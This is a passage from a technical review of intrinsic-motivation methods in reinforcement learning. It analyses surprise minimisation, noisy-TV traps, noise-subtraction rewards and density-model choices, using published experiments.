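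A designer can't use the gap as an advance warning either, because computing it requires a trained SMiRL agent. A large fall in entropy also doesn't show that the agent has learned to play. Berseth and colleagues report that in Assault, the SMiRL agent hid on the left of the screen, although it was also good at shooting ships.

### Ending the game early

SMiRL agents found an easier way to stay predictable, even in environments that become disordered on their own. In the Doom scenarios, they learned to end the episode as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state. In Tetris, they quickly stacked pieces in a single tower until the game ended, which left most of the board unchanged.

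In Tetris, the reward also favours a short game. It is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, so each extra step either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a skilled player loses 5 units of reward per step over 100 steps, for a total of −500. A player that loses 15 units per step but ends the game after four steps gets a better total, −60, even though its average step is three times as surprising.

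Berseth and colleagues blocked these strategies by changing the environments. In Doom, they made the agent invulnerable so that fireballs couldn't end the episode. In Tetris, they used "soft resets", where the board empties after a loss but the episode continues and the density model keeps its history. They also fixed the length of training episodes at 500 steps in both games. Losing at Tetris still emptied the board, so it could have remained attractive, but the trained agents stopped losing.

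The robot tasks did not depend on early endings in the same way. With fixed-length episodes, SMiRL still reduced falls at the cliff and on the pedestal, but the learning algorithm had difficulty on the moving platform.

Because of these changes, we should be careful about the claim that SMiRL learns without supervision. The agent never received a task reward, but the designers changed the rules after watching it and deciding that dying early didn't count as a solution. Under the original rules, the agent learned to lose quickly with the same reward.

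A different approach is to make the end of the episode surprising. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) tried this in Flappy Bird, a game where the player must keep flapping to stay in the air and pass through gaps between pipes. Alongside its other observations, the agent receives a signal that is 1 while it is in the game and 0 when it is not, and it minimises surprise about that signal only. An untrained agent survives for roughly 19 to 62 steps, so nearly all of its early readings are 1, and a 0 becomes surprising without anyone labelling it as bad.

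Ovalle and Lucas chose this signal because they assumed that raw observations in such a fast-changing game would be too irregular to guide an agent towards survival. The method avoids the incentive to die early, but the designer has to decide that the agent should find continued presence familiar.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes changing the environment by limiting resources such as energy, so that an agent can't maintain an otherwise stable behaviour forever. An agent that sat still would eventually run out of energy. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and if running out ended the episode, an agent might still prefer that to working.

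### When the quiet place is hard to reach

In HauntedHouse, a partially observed grid world, the agent has to go through a period of high surprise to reach the most predictable place. Enemies chase the agent from the left side of the map. A safe room on the right keeps them out, but to reach it the agent has to find and pass through doors whose positions change in every episode. The search is surprising, but the room then stays quiet for the rest of the episode.

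SMiRL alone didn't explore enough to reach the safe room. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for going to rarely visited locations, the agent found the room and learned to search for the doors. Its surprise was higher early in the episode and much lower later.

This failure differs from the empty-room behaviour in Rhinehart and colleagues' two-room world, where the agent earns more reward by looking away from the particles. In HauntedHouse, the agent would earn more reward in the safe room, but it can't learn the value of a place it has never reached. Adding a count bonus led it to explore enough to reach the room. Adding forward-model curiosity had a similar effect on the moving platform, where SMiRL alone learned to jump forward but not to walk well. With the extra exploration, the robot's gait improved and it stayed on longer.

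The safe room is also a hiding place, since the agent only gets away from the enemies. HauntedHouse counts as a success because its designers wanted an escape, whereas the two-room world's designers wanted the agent to stop the particles. The reward is not affected by this difference, because it depends only on how predictable the agent's view becomes.

### Later tests

Berseth returned to surprise minimisation with three other researchers in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, using five random starts. The earlier Tetris result held up. The surprise-minimising agent consistently survived to the 200-step limit, and the familiarity reward trained it better than the game's own reward did. In a static maze, the agent stood still, as the theory predicts.

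In a less obvious failure, the surprise-minimising agent scored zero in the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a road full of moving cars. The cars keep the scene changing, and the player can't stop them. The agent probably scored zero because crossing the road adds variety to the picture without removing any, so it does better by staying put. An agent therefore learns something useful from disorder only if it can reduce the disorder, and only if reducing it is easier than avoiding it.

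Skill and predictability can also be unrelated. In simplified versions of Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, agents trained on the game score had about the same entropy as random agents, so lower entropy couldn't have been a guide to good play in those games.

A larger test by Furutanpey and Dustdar in 2026, with 15 random starts, weakens the case for SMiRL. In their maze, SMiRL's best exit rate averaged over 20 episodes was 1%, while RND, a novelty-seeking method, reached 100%. SMiRL also caught fewer butterflies than RND in the butterfly world, which should suit it because each catch removes a moving object. Over all of training, SMiRL averaged 2.71 catches per episode and RND averaged 3.26, compared with the 2.45 they calculated for policies that ignore where the butterflies are.

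One explanation for RND's success is that catching butterflies also produces novelty. Furutanpey and Dustdar found that this was the main reason their own agent, which has a count-based novelty bonus, caught butterflies. Each catch leads to a state with fewer butterflies, and the agent has seen such states less often. Agents with opposite rewards can therefore favor the same action.

The comparison is limited because Furutanpey and Dustdar were proposing a rival method and ran SMiRL with its published settings, without tuning it for their worlds. They also trained for 250,000 steps in the butterfly world, while the surprise minimiser in the 2024 experiments learned to catch butterflies when trained for 10 million, so SMiRL may just need much more training.

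In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) tested whether surprise minimisation makes agents more cautious. They compared eight mice with simulated agents in an arena where a robot predator chased them. The mice often waited near the entrance and followed the walls, while the agents headed straight for the goal. Adding a surprise-minimising reward based on SMiRL barely changed the agents' routes.

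This result is weak evidence against SMiRL, because Han and colleagues replaced the density model with the prediction error of a forward model. A forward model may make perfect predictions along a fast, dangerous route, whereas a density model fitted to the episode would give a high reward for staying near the entrance. The paper's formula also has the opposite sign from SMiRL's, so it rewards unlikely states, although the text describes it as penalising them. If the code followed the formula, the experiment tested a novelty-seeking agent.

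### Surprise over more than one episode

Berseth and colleagues measured surprise within single episodes and left longer periods to future work. Their variant with learned features kept its image encoder between episodes but reset the density estimate in each one. The 2024 experiments also reset it each episode.

If the density model never restarted, an agent with a long history would take much longer to find a new place less surprising than its old one. In the shelter example, the agent had spent ten steps outside, and from the third step indoors, each step was less surprising than a step in the weather. After 10,000 steps outside, the model would have about 1,250 sightings of each weather picture and only the one sighting of the shelter it started with. A step indoors would then become less surprising than a step outside only after about 1,250 steps inside.

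Learning without restarts is also difficult for reasons unrelated to surprise. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares agents that learn tasks over one long lifetime with agents that return to a starting state every 200 steps or after finishing the task. When the agents had to make a salad in a static world, those with restarts solved 12% of the test tasks and those without solved none. The agents without restarts often got stuck in corners or in areas with no resources. They had task rewards, so a surprise-minimising agent without such rewards would have even less reason to leave.

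Letting the density model discard old observations would shorten the wait in the shelter example. But if the model keeps only the last 100 steps, any unchanging place becomes completely familiar after 100 steps there, so the agent would also adapt sooner to an empty corner.

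## How can an agent rewarded for novelty end up in predictable places?

A novelty-seeking agent can stop exploring and stay somewhere it already knows well, although it is best known for getting stuck in front of noise. An unexplored place may look like a known one, so the agent gets no bonus for visiting it, or the bonus may run out once the agent has learned what it can. Designers can also cause the problem by penalizing noise so heavily that the agent avoids anything random.

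### Trapped by noise

Pathak and colleagues tried to make their 2017 curiosity reward ignore noise. It measures prediction error on learned features of the picture, which should contain only what the agent can affect, so TV static that the agent can't control should earn no reward. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues got around this protection by giving the agent a remote control for the TV. The noise then depended on the agent's actions, which made the agent vulnerable to it again.

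One test in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses MountainCar, a simple task in which an agent drives a car in a valley, and adds a control that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers. Agents with Pathak and colleagues' reward covered 91% of the combinations of position and speed without the added control, but 13% with it.

Researchers had expected some other methods to resist this kind of noise. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) tested several of them in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, with five random starts each. In MiniGrid, a grid world of connected rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. In Space Invaders and a Mario platform game, an extra action replaced the next frame with copies of a randomly chosen photograph.

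The noise trapped RND agents in all three environments. In the two games, but not in MiniGrid, it also trapped agents rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble of forward models. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both methods fail when the trap contains many new states, as it does when the agent can call up a new image at every step.

### New places that look familiar

Suppose ten identical rooms stand in a row, with a garden behind the last one. An agent with a count-based bonus like Bellemare and colleagues' has spent 100 steps in the first room, so the view there now earns only 0.005. The second room looks the same, so entering it earns no more than staying put. The garden would earn 0.05 because the agent has never seen it, but it is ten doors away.

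The agent may still reach the garden by chance. If it moves at random between neighbouring rooms, it needs 100 moves on average to pass through the ten doors, because this number grows with the square of the distance. With 100 identical rooms, it would need 10,000.

A forward model doesn't solve this problem. Once it has learned that each door leads to another identical picture, it predicts every step along the row correctly, so the prediction error is zero. The error is still zero if the model tracks how many doors the agent has passed, because the pictures are the same. The agent would need a bonus for reaching a new position, which it would have to infer from its history because the picture doesn't show it.

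Aliasing can also make a predictable world look noisy. Suppose two corridors look the same, but one leads to a red room and the other to a blue room. If the agent uses both equally often, a forward model given only the current picture has 1 bit of surprise at the end of every corridor, however long it trains, while a model also given the last turning has none. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, point out that any part of the world too complicated for the model also looks random to the agent. Such a part becomes a trap if the model's errors are concentrated there.

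The agent's own features may also create aliasing. If they leave out everything the agent can't affect, a new region that differs from a known one only in scenery may produce the same features and earn no bonus. This follows from the design of the features, but real networks may not discard all of the scenery.

There is little experimental evidence on how often aliasing stops exploration. In a maze built by Jarrett and colleagues, the agent saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it, so many parts of the maze probably looked alike. RND agents still reached all four points used to measure progress. The 3D maze in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* had different textures in each room, which removed most of the aliasing between rooms.

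### When the bonus runs out

The same RND agents later stopped exploring the maze, and their performance dropped suddenly. Jarrett and colleagues attribute this to vanishing rewards. The maze was small, so the predictor had learned the target's output for every view, and no state earned a bonus any more.

When the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good, including standing still. The agent has no incentive to seek out quiet places, and its final behaviour depends on details such as how the learning algorithm breaks ties. If moving carries even a small penalty, standing still becomes the best policy.

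Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw a similar decline in Mario. Their agent covered less distance after reaching a peak, so they trained agents with other curiosity rewards for longer, and these declined too. They suspect the agents had no reason to return to parts of the game they could already predict.

The bonus can also fade too early, while distant territory is still unexplored. Most learning algorithms discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues used, a bonus of 1 at the end of a 500-step walk is worth 0.0066 at the start. If the agent's current location still yields a leftover bonus of 0.0001 per step, staying there forever is worth 0.01, so the agent does better by staying. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Jarrett and colleagues used, the walk is worth 0.61 and staying is worth 0.1.

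Intrinsic reward can recover after it fades. In the *Beyond Noisy-TVs* experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents' intrinsic reward declined as they ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply after about 20 million steps, when they entered a region they had never seen. Some randomness in the policy may be enough to bring an agent to such a region, unless the way there is long or dangerous.

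Removing the reward for noise makes it harder to keep the intrinsic reward from fading. Jarrett and colleagues want a reward that converges to zero once the agent has learned everything predictable, since any reward that remains must come from noise. An agent that also has a task can then concentrate on it, but an agent with only the intrinsic reward has nothing left to pursue.

### Subtracting the expected noise

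Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a method of their own, the aleatoric mapping agent. Its network makes two predictions about each next observation: the average value of each pixel and the variance around that average. The reward is the prediction error minus the noise the network expected:

reward = ‖o′ − m‖² − w × V

Here o′ is the next observation, m is the predicted average, V is the sum of the predicted variances, and w is a weighting constant. If a pixel is random with a variance of 4, its squared error averages 4 even under a perfect model. When w is 1 and the network has learned the variance, the average reward from that pixel is zero.

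The network learns both predictions by minimising the following quantity for each pixel, where e is the error, v is the predicted variance and b is a constant called the uncertainty budget:

e²/v + b × ln v

A higher v reduces the first term but increases the second. If the average squared error is E, the best value of v is E/b. The average reward from noise the network has fully learned is therefore

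E × (1 − w/b)

With w = b = 1, the average reward for noise is zero. Mavor-Parker and colleagues chose w = 2 and b = 1 for the games, which gives an average reward of −E. In MiniGrid they chose w = 1 and b = 0.1, which gives −9E, although they also clipped the reward there to between 0 and 1.

Under the settings for the games, an agent that has learned all it can receives zero reward in a perfectly predictable place and negative reward anywhere else. It therefore has the same reason to settle in a dark room as a surprise-minimising agent. The reward was supposed to stop noise from attracting the agent, but with w greater than b, it gives the agent a reason to avoid noise.

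As a result, an agent can miss something useful. Suppose a screen shows static with a total variance of 4 and a caption that the model hasn't yet learned to predict. The caption adds 1 to the squared error, making it 5. If the network predicts a variance of exactly 4, the reward is 5 − 4 = 1 with w = 1, but 5 − 8 = −3 with w = 2, so in the second case the agent avoids the screen even though it could learn from the caption.

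Even with w = b = 1, the agent may lose interest in the caption too soon, because the network adjusts its variance to match its total error, whatever the cause. If the network learns to predict an error of 5 before it learns to predict the caption, the reward falls to zero and the caption remains unlearned.

### Has this over-correction happened?

Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried several values of w and b. The table shows their results alongside the average reward the formula gives for fully learned noise, before any clipping, as a multiple of E. The Mario results are the greatest distances the agents reached. The MiniGrid results come from an early version of the code and count the new states found by one of 16 parallel copies of the agent.

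| Environment | w | b | Reward for noise (× E) | Result without TV | Result with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| Mario | 1 | 1 | 0 | 725 | 814 |
| Mario | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 598 | 641 |
| Mario | 2 | 1 | −1 | 616 | 715 |
| Mario | 2 | 10 | 0.8 | 1,092 | 451 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | −4 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | −9 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
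| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 44 | 3 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | −19 | 115 | 107 |

In Mario, the TV reduced the distance only under the two settings that leave a positive reward for noise. In MiniGrid, the theoretically neutral setting of w = b = 1 led to only 5 new states instead of 85. The agents did well only when the formula gave noise a strongly negative reward.

Clipping may partly explain the difference, if these runs clipped negative rewards to zero as the main MiniGrid runs did. Suppose the squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and the predicted variance is 1. The reward is then −1 or 1 and averages zero. After clipping, it is 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, so the agent is again rewarded for noise. A much larger predicted variance prevents this because it exceeds nearly every individual squared error.

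Without a TV, the results in the table show no consistent sign that strong subtraction harms exploration. In Mario, agents went furthest with b = 10, which subtracts only a fifth of the noise, but they did worst with the setting that subtracts half of it. In MiniGrid, agents found the most new states with the strongest subtraction. However, neither environment has much natural randomness, so an agent that avoids noise has little to lose.

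In the Atari game Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes and robs banks, which reappear in random places whenever the player leaves one maze and enters another. Agents with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward repeatedly went in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions are hard to predict. The aleatoric mapping agents learned not to rob banks, so the police never chased them as they drove around.

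We would expect an agent that loses reward for noise to avoid the banks, and w was 2 in these runs. But four of the five agents covered the maze well, two of them extremely well, so avoiding the police didn't stop them from exploring. The fifth stopped exploring, which either fading or over-correction could explain. The formula therefore clearly implies over-correction in these agents, but the evidence that it occurs is only suggestive.

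In MiniGrid, the noisy TV had almost no effect on the number of states the method's agents visited. In the two games, its agents outperformed all the alternatives when the TV was present, but both RND and the method of Pathak and colleagues did better without it.

### Networks that learn to expect their own errors

Training a network to predict its own variance can cause another problem, which affects both what the network learns and how the agent is rewarded. In ordinary training, the correction to a prediction is proportional to the error, so an error of 10 produces ten times the correction of an error of 1. When the network also predicts a variance, the correction is 2e/v, where e is the error and v is the predicted variance, so a high predicted variance weakens it. If v has already adjusted to e², the correction is 2/e. An error of 1 then produces a correction of 2, while an error of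 10 produces a correction of only 0.2.

The network therefore learns most slowly where its errors are largest. Those errors stay large, so the predicted variance stays high and the gradient that would correct them stays weak. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) describe this failure in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. They propose multiplying each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some or all of the lost gradient.

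The neglect could also reinforce itself through the data an exploring agent collects. Once the network predicts a large error somewhere, the agent gets little or no reward there, stops visiting, and collects no more examples for the network to learn from. Mavor-Parker and colleagues didn't test for this, but they acknowledge that their method may not remove exactly the part of the error caused by noise. They also warn that variance predictions become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, where a novelty-seeking agent most needs them.

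### Explaining outcomes in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues avoid predicting the amount of noise. They start from the idea that someone who understands a dice game can't predict the roll but can explain the result afterward. If a player bet on six and lost, the die must have landed on another number. An agent that can explain an outcome this way has nothing more to learn from it, however unpredictable the outcome was.

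The method uses three networks:

- The generator looks at the current state, the action and what happened next, and produces a "hindsight vector", which should contain only what was unpredictable.
- The reconstructor tries to work out what happened next from the state, the action and the hindsight vector.
- The critic estimates how much the hindsight vector depends on the state and action, by trying to pick the right vector from a batch of others.

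The reward is the reconstructor's squared error divided by a constant λ, plus the critic's estimate of dependence. The policy learns to increase this reward, while the generator and reconstructor learn to reduce it.

If a fair coin toss controls a lamp, the hindsight vector only has to contain the result of the toss. The reconstructor then makes no error, so the agent gets no reward for watching the lamp. An ordinary forward model would mispredict the lamp half the time, however long it trained.

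Without the critic, the generator could copy the whole outcome into the hindsight vector. The reconstructor would then make no errors even in places the agent had never seen, and the agent would have no reason to explore. Hindsight can therefore over-correct by removing the reward for genuine novelty too early, although it doesn't drive the agent away from noise, because the squared error can't go below zero.

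Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for small enough λ, the reward is at least the KL divergence between the true next-state probabilities and the agent's model of them. They also prove that the reward reaches zero when the networks are perfect. With continuous observations, however, the two results can't both hold for any fixed λ. The required λ depends on how much randomness remains once the hindsight vector is known. When the networks are perfect, none remains, so no positive λ is small enough. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the design than for the behaviour of a trained agent. Jarrett and colleagues also left the critic's term out of the agent's reward in their experiments, because it stayed close to zero.

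Researchers added the hindsight method to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity algorithm that predicts a learned summary of the next observation, and ran most tests with three random starts. In a maze, they made obstacles move at random, added random pixels to a quarter of the frames, or added random pixels whenever the agent chose to do nothing. With the moving obstacles, the original algorithm got stuck after about two of the four points used to track progress. When doing nothing produced random pixels, it kept doing nothing. With the hindsight method, agents explored as well as they did without noise, although random pixels on a quarter of the frames slowed them slightly.

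Jarrett and colleagues also tested *Montezuma's Revenge* with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The original algorithm made almost no progress on intrinsic reward alone, while the agents with hindsight found most of the rooms. These agents found about 25% fewer rooms and scored about 75% less than in the ordinary game. The researchers explain that sticky actions also make the game harder to survive, so the agents spent more of their time in the early rooms.

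Jarrett and colleagues tested whether the hindsight vector contained too much information by training one network to predict the next observation from the vector alone and another to predict it from the state and action. The first network had the larger error, so the vector had not simply copied the outcome. They concluded that some predictable information leaked into the vector, although the critic prevented most of the leakage.

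There is also indirect evidence that leakage reduces exploration. Weakening the penalty on the hindsight vector made agents explore less in the ordinary version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, where almost nothing is random. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that more of the predictable information leaked into the vector, which would be over-correction, but they didn't measure the leakage directly.

The critic may be least effective where exploration matters most. If the next picture depends on the current one through a rule too complicated for the reconstructor to learn, the critic may also fail to recognise that rule. The generator could then put information about the next picture in the hindsight vector without a penalty, and the agent would treat a learnable rule as noise.

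### Rewarding improvement

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding an agent when its model improves. Its method, learning progress monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large the error of the previous version of the dynamics model would have been in the same situation. Both networks update at regular intervals. The reward is

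reward = predicted log error of the previous version − log error of the current version

If the average squared error falls from 4 to 2, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it stays at 4 because the remaining error is noise, the reward averages zero.

Because the reward uses logarithms, it depends on the ratio of the errors. With the screen of static from the earlier example, learning the caption reduces the squared error from 5 to 4 and earns a total of 0.22. If the same caption appeared without static and learning it reduced the error from 1 to 0.01, the total would be 4.6. Noise can therefore remove most of the reward for an agent's progress, though it doesn't make the reward negative on average.

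The error model also has no data about new places, so the reward can briefly penalise novelty. Suppose the error model has learned from familiar rooms to predict a squared error of 0.1, but the dynamics model's squared error in a new room is 4. The first reward there is ln 0.1 − ln 4, or −3.7. The agent earns a positive reward only after both networks have learned something about the room. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, the reward rose when agents entered a new part of the game, which suggests that the penalty didn't prevent exploration there.

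The paper's main theorem relates the reward to information gain, defined as the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters after and before seeing the data. It assumes that the log-likelihood of the data is −c times the log of the mean squared error, plus a constant. Under this assumption,

reward ≥ information gain ÷ c

For n independent observations with Gaussian noise, c is n/2. According to the theorem, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, as long as different errors correspond to different likelihoods.

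This lower bound doesn't guarantee that more information gain means more reward, although the paper interprets it as a monotone relationship. With c = 1, information gains of 1 and 2 could earn rewards of 5 and 3 without breaking the bound. The theorem also averages over all the parameters the agent considered possible, while the real error model learns from the past errors of one network. In practice the reward can be negative, which the theory rules out.

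The paper uses a second theorem to argue that the error model is necessary, because comparing the current network with a single earlier one could give a negative reward even when the agent has gained information. The proof requires the earlier network to fit the data better than the current one, which can't happen if the current network is the best possible fit, as the paper recommends. Averaging is still useful, because a single comparison could give zero reward when there is information to gain.

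In the first experiment, networks were trained, without an agent, to predict the second of two handwritten digits. If the first was a 0, the second was the same image, and if the first was a 1, the second was a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps with learning progress monitoring, and after about 400 with the aleatoric mapping agent's reward. During those 400 steps, the aleatoric mapping reward differed between the random and predictable pairs, so an agent might have favoured the random ones for a while.

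In the 3D maze, agents could visit 2,176 different states. Averaged over ten random starts, agents rewarded for learning progress visited 1,434 states when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph, the best results of any method tested. The paper claims they also did best without noise, but their average of 1,347.6 across the three conditions implies about 1,269 states without noise, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by agents rewarded for reaching states far from those already visited in the episode.

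In the Atari experiments, agents also received the game score. Those with the learning-progress reward did best in four of six comparisons. When idle actions produced random photographs, these agents' scores fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score when they were added. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

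### Disagreement between models

Another approach rewards the agent for the variance between the predictions of a deep ensemble of forward models. Suppose three models estimate the chance of heads for a fair coin as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which gives a variance of 0.06. With enough tosses, all three converge on 0.5 and the variance falls to zero, even though none of them can predict the next toss. The method therefore doesn't need to estimate noise and subtract it, and the reward can't become negative.

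The models may need a lot of data before they agree about noisy images. If each learns from its own sample of n frames of static, the variance between their estimates is about v/n for each pixel, where v is the pixel's variance. A game frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 pixels, so after 1,000 frames the total disagreement is still about 7v, which may exceed the disagreement about a small new object elsewhere. The models also have to predict what follows each random frame, and they may disagree because they've never seen that frame. This may be why Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that random photographs trapped ensembles in the games and that random pixels were even worse.

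Ensembles can also fail by giving too little reward. Jarrett and colleagues note that the models often converge on the same outputs too early. If all of them make the same wrong prediction, the agent gets no reward in a place where it still has something to learn, just as it would if over-correction had subtracted too much from the reward.

The MountainCar experiment directly compares these methods, except for hindsight, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* didn't test. The table gives the share of states each method covered, averaged over five random starts.

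| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues' curiosity | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Random Network Distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress monitoring did best with noise, but its lead over the ensemble was small compared with its variation between runs. Without noise, it covered less than the ensemble, possibly because of its protection against noise. The ensemble's disadvantage is having to train several models.

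The aleatoric mapping agent had the lowest coverage even when there was no noise to subtract. Its network may have treated errors caused by a lack of learning as noise, and so subtracted too much. But poor settings could also explain the result, since it comes from a paper proposing a rival method, and RND, which subtracts nothing, also covered less than half of the states.

A better test would let the agent choose between a quiet room it already knows and a noisy room containing something it can learn. The closest experiment is probably one by Jarrett and colleagues, who added lasting random noise to every pixel of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents with hindsight coped with this much better than the original algorithm, so they could still learn from pictures partly hidden by noise. However, the noise covered the whole game, so the agents had no quiet place to retreat to.

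## Which choices in a simple density model decide which states are favoured?

How strongly a quiet place attracts a surprise-minimising agent depends on the agent's density model. Which of two rooms counts as more familiar can differ between two models fitted to the same experience. Even if the same room is more familiar under both, the difference in surprise may be a few nats under one model and thousands under the other. (A nat is the unit of surprise measured with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Most surprise-minimising agents have used very simple models, which treat every pixel or cell separately and keep one or two numbers for each. The designer still has to choose the type of distribution, how much past experience it covers, and what form the observations take.

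### Gaussian, Bernoulli and categorical models

For continuous observations, Berseth and colleagues gave each dimension its own Gaussian, or bell curve. The model records the mean m and the standard deviation σ of the values a pixel has taken so far in the episode. The reward for a new value x is then

reward per pixel = −ln σ − (x − m)² ÷ 2σ²

and the agent receives the sum over all pixels. (The formula leaves out a constant of −0.92, which is the same at every step.) Once the model fits well, the squared deviation averages σ², so the average reward is −ln σ − ½. This grows without limit as the variation shrinks. Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per pixel. Fickinger and colleagues used 1,600 Gaussians for their Atari and Doom agents, one for each pixel in a stack of four 20 by 20 frames. Across all of them, the same reduction is worth about 3,684 nats per step.

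For binary observations such as the Tetris board, Berseth and colleagues used a Bernoulli model, which records the share of steps p in which each cell has been full. The reward is ln p if the cell is full and ln(1 − p) if it is empty, so the average is

p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This value always lies between −ln 2 and zero, so the average reward on a 40-cell board can differ by at most 40 × ln 2, about 28 nats, between the tidiest and the messiest play.

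The two models also differ in which improvements they reward most. The table compares them on a single cell that is full (1) for some share of steps and empty (0) otherwise. The Gaussian's σ cannot fall below 0.01.

| Share of steps full | Bernoulli average reward | Gaussian average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 10% | −0.33 | 0.70 |
| 1% | −0.06 | 1.81 |
| 0% | 0 | 4.61 |

Under the Bernoulli model, most of the gain comes from reducing activity in an unpredictable cell, and removing the last 1% of activity accounts for only 8% of the total gain. Under the Gaussian model, removing that last 1% accounts for 63%. An agent with a Gaussian model therefore has much more to gain from finding a place that is perfectly still.

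It also has more to lose by leaving one. Suppose a pixel has stayed near 0 for 100 steps with σ = 0.01, and the agent then walks into a room where the pixel is 1. The Gaussian penalty for the first step is 1 ÷ 0.0002, or 5,000 nats, for that pixel alone. The next step costs only 47, because the outlier has already widened the curve. A Bernoulli model that starts with an imaginary count of one full and one empty step gives the change a probability of 1/102, which is a surprise of 4.6 nats. (Without starting counts, a cell that had always been empty would have p = 0, and filling it would be infinitely surprising.)

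Gaussian rewards can be positive, because a probability density can exceed one, and their sign depends on the units. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.01, the average reward is 4.11 per pixel. If the same pixels run from 0 to 255, σ becomes 2.55 and the average is −1.44. Changing the units makes no difference in episodes of fixed length, because it shifts the reward at every step by the same amount. But if the agent can end the episode, positive rewards encourage it to continue and negative ones encourage it to stop. The Bernoulli agents that lost at Tetris on purpose could only receive rewards of zero or less.

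In gridworlds, numbers often stand for kinds of object, but a Gaussian treats these codes as quantities. Suppose a light switches at random between two colours with codes 2 and 3, so that σ is 0.5. If the second colour's code were 10, σ would be 4, and the average reward would be 2.1 nats lower for the same light. Relabelling the colours can therefore change which room the agent prefers. A categorical model, which keeps a separate probability for each code, gives the light a surprise of ln 2 under either coding.

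Fickinger and colleagues switched to categorical models in their gridworlds, with 12 classes for each cell of a seven-by-seven view. They report that this significantly improved the results, but they don't say by how much. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* tested its choice of a Bernoulli model for binary worlds by running its agent with a Gaussian model instead, over five random starts. That comparison measures game scores for an agent that chooses between seeking and avoiding surprise, so a difference in score could come from a change in that choice as well as from a preference for different states.

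Results from the Atari game Freeway show that the type of distribution is only part of the explanation. The surprise-minimising agent never crossed the road in the 2024 experiments, but SMiRL earned the highest score of the methods compared in Fickinger and colleagues' experiments. Both groups modelled the pixels as independent Gaussians, but they used different learning algorithms and image sizes and reset the model at different times. Fickinger and colleagues also plotted only the best three of six runs. Any of these could explain the opposite results.

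### Variance floors and reward scaling

If a pixel never changes, σ is zero and the Gaussian reward is infinite. A working program needs a lower limit on σ, or variance floor, though Berseth and colleagues don't mention one. The simplest kind replaces σ with a fixed value f whenever σ is smaller than f, so the reward for a pixel can't exceed −ln f.

The floor sets the noise level below which further reductions in noise earn the agent little. With f = 0.05, the agent earns an average of 2.98 per pixel in a room with σ = 0.01 and 3.00 in a room with σ = 0.001. Over 1,600 pixels, the difference is 32 nats. With a floor of 0.001 or lower, it would be 3,684. An agent that minimises entropy exactly would seek out the quietest room however small its advantage, but an agent with a high floor has little reason to. A designer who knows how noisy the sensor is could set the floor at that level, so that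 the agent wouldn't choose between rooms on the basis of sensor noise.

Reward scaling matters less when an agent has only an intrinsic reward and episodes of fixed length, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the best policy unchanged. Scale becomes important when the agent also has a task reward. In the 2024 version of Tetris, losing had a task reward of −100. That penalty is larger than the full 28-nat range of the Bernoulli model's average reward, but it would be very small compared with a difference of 3,684 nats.

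The program normalised the 2024 agents' training rewards by subtracting a rolling average and dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the numbers manageable, but a few extreme surprises can shrink the differences between all the other rewards. If one step in a thousand has a reward of −5,000 and the others are close to zero, the standard deviation is about 158. A difference of 4 nats between two rooms then becomes 0.025, which a learning agent may not detect among its estimation errors. Clipping the extreme values would help, but all surprises beyond the limit would then receive the same penalty.

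### One mode or several

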